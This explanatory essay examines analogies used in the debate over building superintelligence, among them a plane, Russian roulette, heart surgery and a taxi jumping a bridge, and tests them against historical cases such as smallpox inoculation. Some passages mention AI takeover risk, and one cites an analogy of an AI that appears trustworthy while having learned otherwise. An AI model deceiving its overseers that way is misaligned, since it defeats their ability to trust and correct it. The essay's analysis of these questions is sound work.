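# Risky Surgery, Voyages and Feared Technologies: Analogies for Accepting the Risks of Advanced AI

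## Why warnings about AI are answered with cases where taking a risk was wise

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that would outdo people at nearly everything, and some of the researchers who know the technology best think it could kill everyone. Nothing like this has happened before, so people arguing about whether to go ahead compare it to situations they already understand. Those who want caution talk about airplanes, insurance and loaded revolvers. Their opponents talk about operations on dying patients, explorers, and machines that people once feared but now take for granted. A counter-analogy is a familiar case offered in reply to another analogy to support the opposite conclusion.

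In this dispute, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word common with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he was already using it in much this sense a decade earlier. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) said the chess computer Deep Blue was not a superintelligence because it was good at only one thing.

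P(doom) is the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but people define it differently. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the paper at the center of the current argument, counts only extinction. Other people include outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Two people who agree on how likely each outcome is can therefore quote different figures.

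Baseline risk is the harm to expect if nobody takes the risky step. A traveler who declines to board a plane may miss a holiday, while a patient who declines heart surgery may die. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether humanity's situation is more like the traveler's or the patient's.

### The analogies for caution

In their March New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. They took the number from a 2022 survey of over 700 AI researchers. By their account, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or more. They wrote that AI companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane." They acknowledged that AI might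 help to defeat cancer or solve the energy crisis, but thought such benefits would be worth little if the foundations of society collapsed.

Household insurance is a less dramatic example of the same point. A homeowner pays every year to insure against a fire that will very probably never happen. Homeowners lose money on average, since the insurer has to cover its costs, but insurance is still sensible because a fire would be ruinous. For AI, the premium is whatever society gives up by going slower or spending more on safety. The comparison works even if P(doom) is low, since people want fire insurance even when they think the chance of a fire is below 10 percent.

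Russian roulette is the harshest of the three. With one round in a six-chamber revolver, the player has about a 17 percent chance of dying and gains nothing by surviving. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that developing superintelligence is like playing with "a live round in almost every chamber," because they believe nobody can control an AI that can improve itself. They advised pausing because "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

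Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also uses Russian roulette, but to make a different complaint. At a 2024 press event reported in ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, he objected to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain." He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow this (Fortune, 2026). In Russell's version, the companies do stand to gain, but they put everyone else at risk as well as themselves.

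Bostrom says he is responding to both versions of the comparison, which he calls misplaced. His reply most directly answers Hunt and Yampolskiy, because he thinks there is reason to hurry. It answers Russell less directly, because Russell's point about who decides would hold even if the gamble were a good one.

### One risk, two baselines

Expected value helps explain why the baseline matters so much. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

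Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten. Anna is healthy, can expect to live another 40 years, and would gain nothing from the operation. Having it would cut her expected remaining life to 0.9 × 40 = 36 years. Ben has a failing heart and can expect to live two more years without the operation, or 20 if it succeeds. Having it would raise his expected remaining life from two years to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

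Anna and Ben face the same 10 percent risk as on the plane, but Anna would be foolish to accept it and Ben to refuse it. P(doom) alone, however alarming, therefore cannot settle whether to build superintelligence, because the decision also depends on what would happen without it and how much there is to gain.

Prudence involves more than maximizing expected value. Bostrom himself points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Someone who refuses is giving more weight to the years they already expect to have than to the years they might gain, which is not obviously irrational.

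### The counter-analogies

The most developed reply is Bostrom's comparison with surgery. He imagines a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who, without a bypass, might live for several more months with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in this position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. Superintelligence might cure diseases and even reverse aging. "The baseline is not safe," he writes, and in his simplest model even a very high risk of extinction is worth accepting. The comparison also covers timing, since a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon but could die before the operation.

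People compare AI to voyages of exploration more often in conversation than in print. They reason that sailors who set out across unmapped oceans knew they might not come back, that some went anyway, and that the world would be poorer if all of them had stayed at home. Hardly anyone has built a serious argument about AI on this. The closest Bostrom comes is the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth," by which he means moving quickly toward the capability and then carefully over its final deployment. The slogan is about how to approach a dock, and he does not use the record of exploration as evidence that great risks pay off. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), has something of the explorer's mood, with talk of a leap that humanity may not get another chance to make, but its reasons concern computing and investment. The analogy is still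 worth testing because the intuition behind it is common.

The appeal to past technologies is older and much more popular. The argument is that people feared earlier inventions, but the inventions spread and life got better. The investor Marc Andreessen is a prominent proponent. His firm a16z, introducing a podcast with him, says that he sees many common fears about technology as "rooted in a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity," and it mentions a "recurring historical pattern" of disruption. Some people who warn about AI concede part of this argument. Yuval Noah Harari, who co-wrote the plane analogy, granted at a festival in 2023 that steam engines and airplanes had prompted similar warnings and that "in the end it was okay." With AI, he said, "in the end is not good enough." According to Fortune (2023), he thought that humanity had needed a century or more of failed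 experiments, with terrible loss of life, to get industrial society somewhat right, and that it might not survive learning that way again.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptical talk, opens with a case where the fear was of total destruction. Before the atomic bomb test of 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the nitrogen in the atmosphere burning. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation, judged the margin of safety satisfactory, and were right. The example can also be used to support warnings about AI, because the physicists could be confident, as the talk itself says, because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

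### Skeptics and accelerationists

Skeptics and accelerationists can both object to a warning about AI, but for different reasons. Skeptics think the danger is small, while accelerationists want to press on and may agree that the danger is large but still think it worth accepting. The two groups are easy to confuse, and they often take the same side in a debate.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected to the plane analogy the day after the essay appeared. Estimates of flight safety, Giansiracusa (2023) argued, rest on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the AI estimates were "completely unscientific, just made-up numbers." This is a good reason to doubt the precision of the 10 percent figure, but it does not show that the true figure is low. Most passengers would not be reassured to learn that engineers had no way of working out how likely a new kind of aircraft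 was to crash. A skeptic needs some further reason to think the danger small, which might be the history of groundless fears or confidence in the technology itself. As an example of such confidence, Hunt and Yampolskiy quote Yann LeCun, then the leading AI scientist at Meta, as saying that AI is "intrinsically good."

The accelerationist blogger Nicholas Decker writes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he is concerned about extinction from AI but would build it "even at a substantial risk" of that outcome if the only alternative were to stop altogether. He argues that everyone alive is going to die anyway, so extinction would only change when they die. To those who say that nobody may impose such a risk on others, he replies that people already impose risks on others in everyday life, since they might run someone over when they drive to work or give friends the flu when they chat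 with them.

Those examples show that exposing other people to some risk is not always wrong, but they don't justify exposing everybody to a substantial one. A commuter who had a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian each morning would lose their license and quite possibly go to prison. So to defend accepting a danger as large as the one he grants, Decker has to rely on his other argument, that death is coming regardless, which is also the reasoning behind the surgery analogy.

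Skeptics and accelerationists need different analogies to answer warnings about AI. A skeptic needs a case in which people's fears were exaggerated, so skeptics cite past technologies. Surgery does not help them, because the patient really might die. An accelerationist needs a case in which the danger was real and someone was right to face it anyway, such as surgery or a voyage. Steam engines do not help accelerationists much, because nobody who adopted one was accepting a serious chance of human extinction.

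The distinction also determines what would change each person's mind. Evidence that AI systems are dangerous should sway a skeptic, but an accelerationist may have already accounted for it. An accelerationist would need to be persuaded that the outlook without advanced AI is better than it looks, that the benefits of AI are smaller, that waiting would make the risk much smaller, or that the wrong people are being counted. A debater who says that the danger is imaginary and then, when pressed, that the risk is worth taking has made two separate claims. Both could be true, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

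### The dispute in 2026

Some recent estimates of the risk from AI are well above the 10 percent in the plane analogy. In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, discussed the risk in a November interview. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. His interviewer, Patel (2026), writes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows the work. Christiano wants the companies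 to pause progress on algorithms until their security is good enough.

Opposition continues, but much of it no longer depends on calling the danger small. In *Despite the risks*, published on November 30, wolajacy accepts a moderate existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin, and holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse. wolajacy predicts that a pause would scare off investors and that restarting would be hard. Three weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thought it unlikely that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about that to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If Grace is right, the alternative to building superintelligence now is building it later, which is much less grim than never building it.

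Others object to what a pause would require. At a DealBook panel in November, described in Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state." His objection is that caution would also harm people, which is different from being skeptical about AI or eager to take the gamble. Bostrom includes a similar worry in a long list of ways a pause might backfire.

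Bostrom's position has drawn particular attention because he had earlier warned about AI. His 2014 book did much to make the dangers of superintelligence a respectable subject, and Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that he was still calling AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change in 2019. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about what people would do with themselves if AI solved everything, and the surgery paper followed. By November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) was presenting him to general readers as the man who thinks people might live to 1,400.

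Bostrom's 2026 paper differs from his best-known earlier work mainly in whose interests it counts. The earlier work took what philosophers call an impersonal view, on which extinction is also bad because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. On that view, as Bostrom notes of another of his papers from 2003, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which considers only what is good for people who already exist. They have a few decades left, which a long delay would use up. Bostrom has not decided that the danger is small. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper "a bit of a shock." In *Full speed ahead!*, he looked for a lower estimate of the risk and did not find one.

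"Change of emphasis" is therefore a better description than "conversion." Bostrom had already raised the question of whether to speed up or hold back in his 2003 paper on the ethics of AI. In the new paper, he leaves the impersonal side for later work and says that the paper does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Haggstrom, unimpressed by these reservations, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late to matter.

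## How to turn an analogy into an argument that can be tested

The plane and heart operation analogies are both persuasive, but they support opposite conclusions. To choose between them, we can ask why the passenger should stay off the plane, why the patient should have the operation, and whether either reason applies to AI. This helps more than adding a third analogy. Philosophers of science have studied how to test analogies this way, because scientists often argue from them and sometimes hold on to bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts that some nineteenth-century physicists spent years treating atoms as tiny tuning forks and looking for the matching frequencies in the light the atoms gave off. Quantum theory later explained this light in a completely different way.

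### What makes an analogy a good one

An argument from analogy uses a familiar situation, the source case, to support a conclusion about a disputed one, the target case. Here the target case is the decision whether to build superintelligence, and how soon. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar. The plane analogy can therefore still hold even though AI does not physically resemble a plane.

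In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse worked out a simple way to write out an analogy. The philosopher Paul Bartha (2015) explains in *Analogy in the natural sciences* that her simplest example compares the Earth with the Moon, as someone might do when wondering whether people live on the Moon. Both are spherical, and known similarities like this make up the positive analogy. The Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, and known differences like this make up the negative analogy. The Earth also has people, but the person asking does not yet know whether the Moon does. That belongs to the neutral analogy, which consists of features of the source case (the Earth) that may or may not be present in the target (the Moon).

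Counting similarities and differences can't settle this case, which has one of each. It wouldn't settle a longer list either, because air matters a great deal to whether people can live somewhere and roundness doesn't. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which offer some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the earlier Mars is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life.

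Hesse therefore looked at how features are related within each case. She wanted the two cases to share some observable properties, and she wanted those properties to be causally linked, in the source case, to the one under discussion. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target was known to lack something essential to the source. Physicists once learned a lot about heat by thinking of it as a fluid, for example. By Hesse's standard, that analogy failed when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change as it flows, whereas the total amount of a fluid stays the same.

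Her conditions are too strict. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, and a mathematician might guess by analogy that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. This is a good guess, even though no cause is involved and a third dimension seems like an essential difference. Bartha keeps the spirit of Hesse's conditions but reduces them to two. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the feature being carried over. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The Moon fails the second condition because people can live on Earth partly thanks to its air, which the Moon lacks.

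In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Bartha allows for predictive, functional and statistical connections as well as causal ones. But he is writing about science, and the AI analogies end in a verdict about what somebody ought to do. Judges have long experience of carrying verdicts from one case to another. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. It reasoned that the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and that the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects.

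The courts looked at why the first decision was right and asked whether the same reason applied in the later cases, as Bartha's two conditions require. They did not rely on how alike the objects were, since ginger beer is no more like a lift than it is like a crane.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any set of formal conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that people will always have to rely partly on intuition, however elaborate the conditions become. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule and replies that he never meant to offer one. He pictures an enthusiastic advocate presenting the analogy to a polite, moderately skeptical critic, and he offers his conditions as a guide to what the two should discuss. That is a realistic aim for a dispute like the one over AI.

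### Five steps

Adapted to decisions about risk, the method looks like this:

1. State the verdict in the source case. If people disagree about that, there is nothing to carry over.
2. State the principle that makes the verdict right.
3. List the features of the case that the principle depends on.
4. Check whether the target case has each of those features, lacks it, or might have it for all anyone knows.
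5. Go back to the source case, change one feature at a time, and see whether the verdict changes.

The first three steps state Bartha's prior association, and the fourth checks the potential for generalization. The fifth guards against getting step 2 wrong, because people are often surer of a verdict than of the reason for it, and several principles may fit the same story. For example, "never gamble with your life" and "never gamble with your life for something trivial" both imply that a traveler shouldn't board the dangerous plane for a trivial trip, and they give different verdicts only when the trip isn't trivial.

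### The taxi at the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Olle Häggström, 2025) has a good case to practice on. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Häggström says you might agree in a Hollywood movie but would decline in real life.

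Nobody is likely to dispute the verdict. A natural candidate for the principle is that people should not take a risk when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. Suppose that everyone in the car can expect to live another 40 years. A 1 percent chance of losing those years is an average loss of nearly five months per person, and the gain is only five minutes. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. Here it is about one in four million, so the risk in the driver's offer is tens of thousands of times too high.

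The principle depends on the size of the gain, the size of the loss, the chance of a crash, what will happen if the taxi waits, and whether there is another way across. Häggström varies the chance of a crash and says he would not object if the driver proposed a maneuver with a fatal risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, since he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. The principle predicts this, because 10<sup>-30</sup> is far below one in four million.

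The next three variations are not Häggström's. They are illustrations, with invented numbers.

Suppose first that one of your relatives is bleeding to death and the hospital is across the canal. Your relative has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the taxi crosses immediately, but only a 40 percent chance if it waits five minutes. Waiting therefore means 0.6 expected deaths. Jumping means a 1 percent chance of four deaths and a 99 percent chance of getting across, after which your relative still has a 10 percent chance of dying, for a total of about 0.14 expected deaths. Jumping is now the better choice, even though the jump itself is as dangerous as before.

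If a second bridge is open nearby, the short detour leaves your relative with an 88 percent chance of surviving, or 0.12 expected deaths, so the driver should take it. If the detour were long enough to lower that chance to 80 percent, jumping would be better again. Someone who opposes the jump therefore has to show both that another bridge exists and that the detour is short enough.

In the final variation, there is no second bridge, and the two uninjured passengers, you and your other relative, tell the driver not to jump. Their objection doesn't change the expected number of deaths. Some people will say that the driver should jump anyway, since a life is at stake and the risk to each objector is only 1 percent. Others will say that nobody may impose even a 1 percent chance of death on a person who has refused it. An ambulance driver who runs a red light also puts other motorists at risk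 without asking them, but the risk to each is much smaller.

| Version of the case | Expected deaths if the taxi jumps | Expected deaths with the best alternative | Break-even risk | Verdict at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0 (wait) | about 1 in 4 million | Wait |
| One passenger is bleeding to death | 0.14 | 0.60 (wait) | about 13% | Jump |
| Bleeding passenger and a nearby second bridge | 0.14 | 0.12 (second bridge) | about 0.5% | Take the second bridge |
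| Bleeding passenger, no second bridge, two passengers object | 0.14 | 0.60 (wait) | about 13% | Open to dispute |

Anyone who thinks the objections matter has to amend the principle, because expected deaths alone can't explain why the last case is harder than the second. Readers could not have learned this from the original story, because the jump there would be foolish even if all the passengers were in favor.

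A tester who changes only one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. In the original case, waiting is perfectly safe, so adding a second bridge makes almost no difference, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that alternatives don't matter. But a second bridge does matter if a passenger is bleeding, because waiting is then dangerous. The tester has to change both features together to find this.

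### From the taxi to AI

Häggström wrote the taxi case as an analogy for Sam Altman's decision, as head of OpenAI, about whether to release GPT-5. He lists three differences between the two situations and says that each gives Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The test partly supports his claim.

One difference is that the passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. How much this matters depends on the break-even risk. If that is one in four million, nobody needs a precise estimate, because any risk large enough to worry about is far above it. If it is 13 percent, a precise estimate matters more, because a 5 percent risk would be acceptable and a 25 percent risk would not. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. That is a reasonable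 rule when the risk is unknown, but somebody still has to set the largest acceptable risk.

He also points out that the stakes are vastly greater. Eight billion lives are at risk instead of four, and a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But multiplying the gain and the loss by the same amount leaves the break-even risk unchanged. Greater stakes justify more restraint only if the loss has grown more than the gain. That is plausible for the release of a chatbot, but less obvious for the superintelligence Bostrom has in mind, which might give each person decades of extra life. Whether losing everyone at once is worse than the sum of the individual deaths is a separate question, and the taxi analogy can't help answer it because it puts only four lives at risk.

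The last difference is consent. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman, as Häggström says, has asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. This difference favors restraint, though Häggström admits it is hard to say what consent would require. A medical patient can refuse treatment, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology, nothing that affects many people would ever go ahead. If people had no veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued, it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström settles for democratic consent, meaning elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In the taxi, that would be something like a majority vote, which is not obviously enough to justify risking the life of a passenger who voted no.

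His list omits what happens if the taxi waits. His passengers arrive five minutes late and are otherwise fine. Bostrom denies that humanity is in that position. He is in effect saying that everyone in the car is already bleeding slowly. People who want a pause can accept this and answer that there is a second bridge, meaning a later and safer attempt. wolajacy, who expects a pause to frighten off investors, doubts that the second bridge would stay open. These disagreements are about AI, the target case, so more detail about taxis will not resolve them. The safety of waiting and the existence of another way across changed the verdict, even though both belong to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy.

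Häggström's paper also provides material for a variation with more than one jump. The driver offers to jump a single bridge, but AI companies release one model after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every release. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. The risks may not be independent, since one safe release could be evidence about the next, but a person who approves one jump still has to ask how many more will follow.

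### The case against AI analogies

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people choose such analogies to suit conclusions they already hold. One of his examples is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison, on a podcast, of AI to a chimpanzee raised by humans. The chimpanzee may seem to have learned to trust people but have drawn quite different lessons from its upbringing. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts that the analogy shows how an AI could look friendly without being so, but denies that it gives any reason to think this likely.

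The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws much the same distinction. Calling an idea plausible can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has some particular degree of probability. A single well-chosen analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation, but it is a poor guide to how probable the idea is, because advocates pick out the similarities and critics the differences, and neither selection is a fair sample.

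Barnett distinguishes three uses of analogies. People use them to explain an unfamiliar concept, to give someone a mental image, or as members of a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how often an outcome occurs and so judge a new case. He argues that only the reference class can become evidence, and only if someone looks for all the relevant cases instead of those that evoke the right mood. By this standard, citing steam engines and airplanes is not yet evidence that feared technologies turn out well, because nobody has counted the ones that didn't.

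Barnett's complaint is strong against analogies that are used to forecast how AI will behave. But the taxi analogy is used to test whether people really accept a principle about risk, and a hand-picked example is fair for that purpose. If someone claims that no sane person would ever accept a 10 percent chance of death, one heart patient who accepted it is enough to refute the claim, no matter who brought the patient up or why. The example refutes only that general claim. Whether humanity has a fatal illness is a question of fact, and anyone who treats the surgery story as evidence that it does is making the mistake Barnett describes.

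In the discussion under Barnett's post, David Manheim objected that there was no better alternative to analogy. Barnett had described his own expectations about AI as a simple extension of current trends. Manheim replied that without a detailed model, such expectations also rest on metaphor and amount to "reasoning by analogy with extra steps." An open analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is. He added that reference classes are always debatable too. Manheim is right that nobody has a full model of an AI that does not exist yet, but the reasoning in some arguments is still easier to inspect than in others. Bostrom's paper includes a mathematical model as well as a surgery analogy, so a critic who dislikes the result can change the numbers and see how the result changes.

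Chris Leong thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy, since most people need something concrete. He suggested that writers pair the analogy they favor with a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where AI falls between the two. Leong thought the podcast had done this quite well, because the host, Rob Wiblin, had contrasted the chimpanzee analogy with the idea of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett objected that the tool comparison was a weak version of the other side's view and not how most intelligent optimists think about AI.

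Their exchange suggests a condition on Leong's proposal, that the other side should choose its own analogy for the pair. The plane and the heart operation meet this condition because each was proposed by people who believe in it. They also differ on a specific point, the baseline, so comparing them gives the two camps something definite to argue about.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is more relaxed about metaphors. He thinks one can't really be wrong, only more or less strained and more or less suitable for some purpose. His review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, collects 55 ways of describing AI, among them a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity, without looking for the correct one. He worries that people adopt a metaphor without noticing, forget the alternatives, credit the technology with traits it lacks or miss ones it has, and stop trying to understand it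 on its own terms. In law the results can last a long time, because a court or legislature may build on the first comparison it accepts.

To guard against this, Maas proposes asking which features a metaphor emphasizes and whether it describes them well, what other metaphors would fit the same features, what the metaphor hides, and what it implies for regulation. Asking what a metaphor hides is particularly useful. For example, calling data "the new oil" draws attention to its value and to whoever extracts it, and away from the people it came from and whether anyone had a right to take it.

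Maas's tolerance suits his material better than it suits the surgery and taxi stories. Most of his 55 entries describe what AI is or does, and someone can call AI both a tool and a weapon without contradiction. The surgery and taxi stories compare the decision to build AI with another decision, and they end in a recommendation, which can be wrong. If humanity can safely wait, the story of the heart patient leads to a bad recommendation.

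His question about what a comparison hides can still improve step 3, since it prompts people to look for features that the storyteller left out. The taxi story, for example, leaves out competition, because there is only one driver and nobody jumps if he waits. Häggström thinks that AI companies press on partly because they believe somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and he insists that this explains their behavior without excusing it. A further variation could test that claim by adding a second driver who is ready to take the wheel and jump if the first one refuses. The first driver's refusal would no longer keep anyone safe, but most passengers would probably still want him to refuse and to call the police. Häggström similarly wants the companies to stop, but he doubts that asking them will be enough, and he calls for regulation in the United States followed by binding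 international agreements.

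## Is doing nothing fatal? Testing the surgery analogy

Bostrom's heart patient is imaginary, but real patients have often accepted a serious risk of death and been right to do so. Some of their decisions are well documented, so we can check why they were right before asking whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Smallpox in Boston

Smallpox broke out in Boston in April 1721. By December, 5,889 people had caught it and 844 of them had died, according to Research History's *The Boston Smallpox Epidemic, 1721*. Smallpox caused more than three-quarters of the town's deaths that year. The minister Cotton Mather and the doctor Zabdiel Boylston promoted inoculation, which meant putting material from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin. Patients usually had a mild case and were then immune for life, but some died.

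A 1911 medical article quoted in US Deadly Events' *1721 — May-Apr 1722, Smallpox, Mass. Bay Colony, esp. Boston & Charlestown* reports six deaths among 280 people inoculated against smallpox, a death rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 14.3 percent among people who caught it naturally. Christian History Institute's *Remedies from danger* gives slightly different figures, with 287 inoculated patients and death rates rounded to 2 and 15 percent.

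The 14 percent overstates the risk of refusing inoculation, because someone who refused might never have caught smallpox. At the 1721 rates, inoculation was safer for anyone whose chance of catching smallpox was above about 15 percent. The real chance was probably much higher. Figures for a later epidemic, collected in US Deadly Events' *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston*, imply that smallpox infected roughly nine in ten of the people who had never had it, stayed in town and weren't inoculated. That year, smallpox killed 9.1 percent of those who caught it naturally, and inoculation killed 1.5 percent of those who chose it.

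Nobody in Boston had such figures at the start. The physician William Douglass called inoculation unproven. That was fair in the summer of 1721, but he also dismissed with racist contempt the African testimony that had helped persuade Mather. The first patients took the risk on the strength of other people's reports, while later patients could see how the first had fared.

### Bernoulli's break-even risk

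In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated how inoculating every newborn would change life expectancy. His paper is available in English, with a commentary by Sally Blower, as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He assumed that each year one in eight people who had not yet had smallpox caught it, and that one in eight of those who caught it died. He then used the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of deaths by age to work out how 1,300 newborns would fare with and without smallpox.

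Babies would live for an average of 26 years and 7 months with smallpox in circulation, and 29 years and 9 months without it. If inoculation killed one baby in 200, which Bernoulli thought was the worst case, the average would still be 29 years and 7 months.

He also worked out the break-even risk. The 1,300 children would live a total of 34,605 years with smallpox and 38,706 without it, so inoculation would lengthen the average life as long as it killed less than about 10.6 percent of the babies (1 − 34,605/38,706). Bernoulli explained that this limit is lower than the one in eight, or 12.5 percent, killed by smallpox because children who died of the disease had usually lived for a few years first, whereas a newborn killed by inoculation would lose those years too.

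The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the calculation within months. According to *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021), he objected that nobody knew how the danger of smallpox varied with age. He also doubted that average life expectancy was the right measure, because a person of 30 might not want to risk dying now for a few more years in old age. He added that statistics would not console a father who had chosen the inoculation that killed his son. D'Alembert still supported inoculation, but he thought the decision was more moral than mathematical.

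### A new heart valve

Severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, is a modern example closer to Bostrom's. Leon and colleagues studied 358 patients whom surgeons had judged unsuitable for conventional surgery, and randomly assigned them to either standard treatment or a replacement valve delivered through an artery in the leg. *Technological Solutions for Cardiac Surgery in the Elderly* reports that 50.7 percent of the patients on standard treatment died within a year, compared with 30.7 percent of those given the valve.

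The procedure itself was dangerous. *Aortic Valve Interventions in Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* puts its death rate at 5 percent in the original PARTNER trial, the research program that included this comparison. But the 30.7 percent already includes any deaths the procedure caused, so the patients who received the valve still did better overall. After five years, according to *Recent advances in aortic valve replacement for aortic stenosis*, 71.8 percent of them had died, compared with 93.6 percent of the others.

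In both cases, someone had counted the deaths without treatment and the deaths from it, and could see what the survivors gained. A patient considering the valve today can rely on those results without trusting a theory of how it should work.

### Bostrom's calculation

For humanity, we have a good count only of the deaths without treatment. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. He uses it to respond to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

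His simplest model, which he calls "go/no-go," compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average living person would have another 40 years without it, a figure rounded from a worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying in a given year at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

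Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so the break-even risk is about 97 percent. Bernoulli used the same method, with his totals for the 1,300 children instead of 40 and 1,400 years.

The general version also allows for life getting better or worse:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

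Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the hazard rate without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch. If a hazard rate never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. The weights *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Multiplying years by these weights gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which health economists use to compare treatments. The break-even risk would rise to 98.6 percent if life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, and to 99.7 percent if it were ten times as good.

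A hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. In reality, 62 million people die each year, less than 1 percent of the world's population, because most people are still too young to be in much danger. The discrepancy does not affect the go/no-go result, which depends only on the average number of years left, but it would matter in calculating how many people die during a delay.

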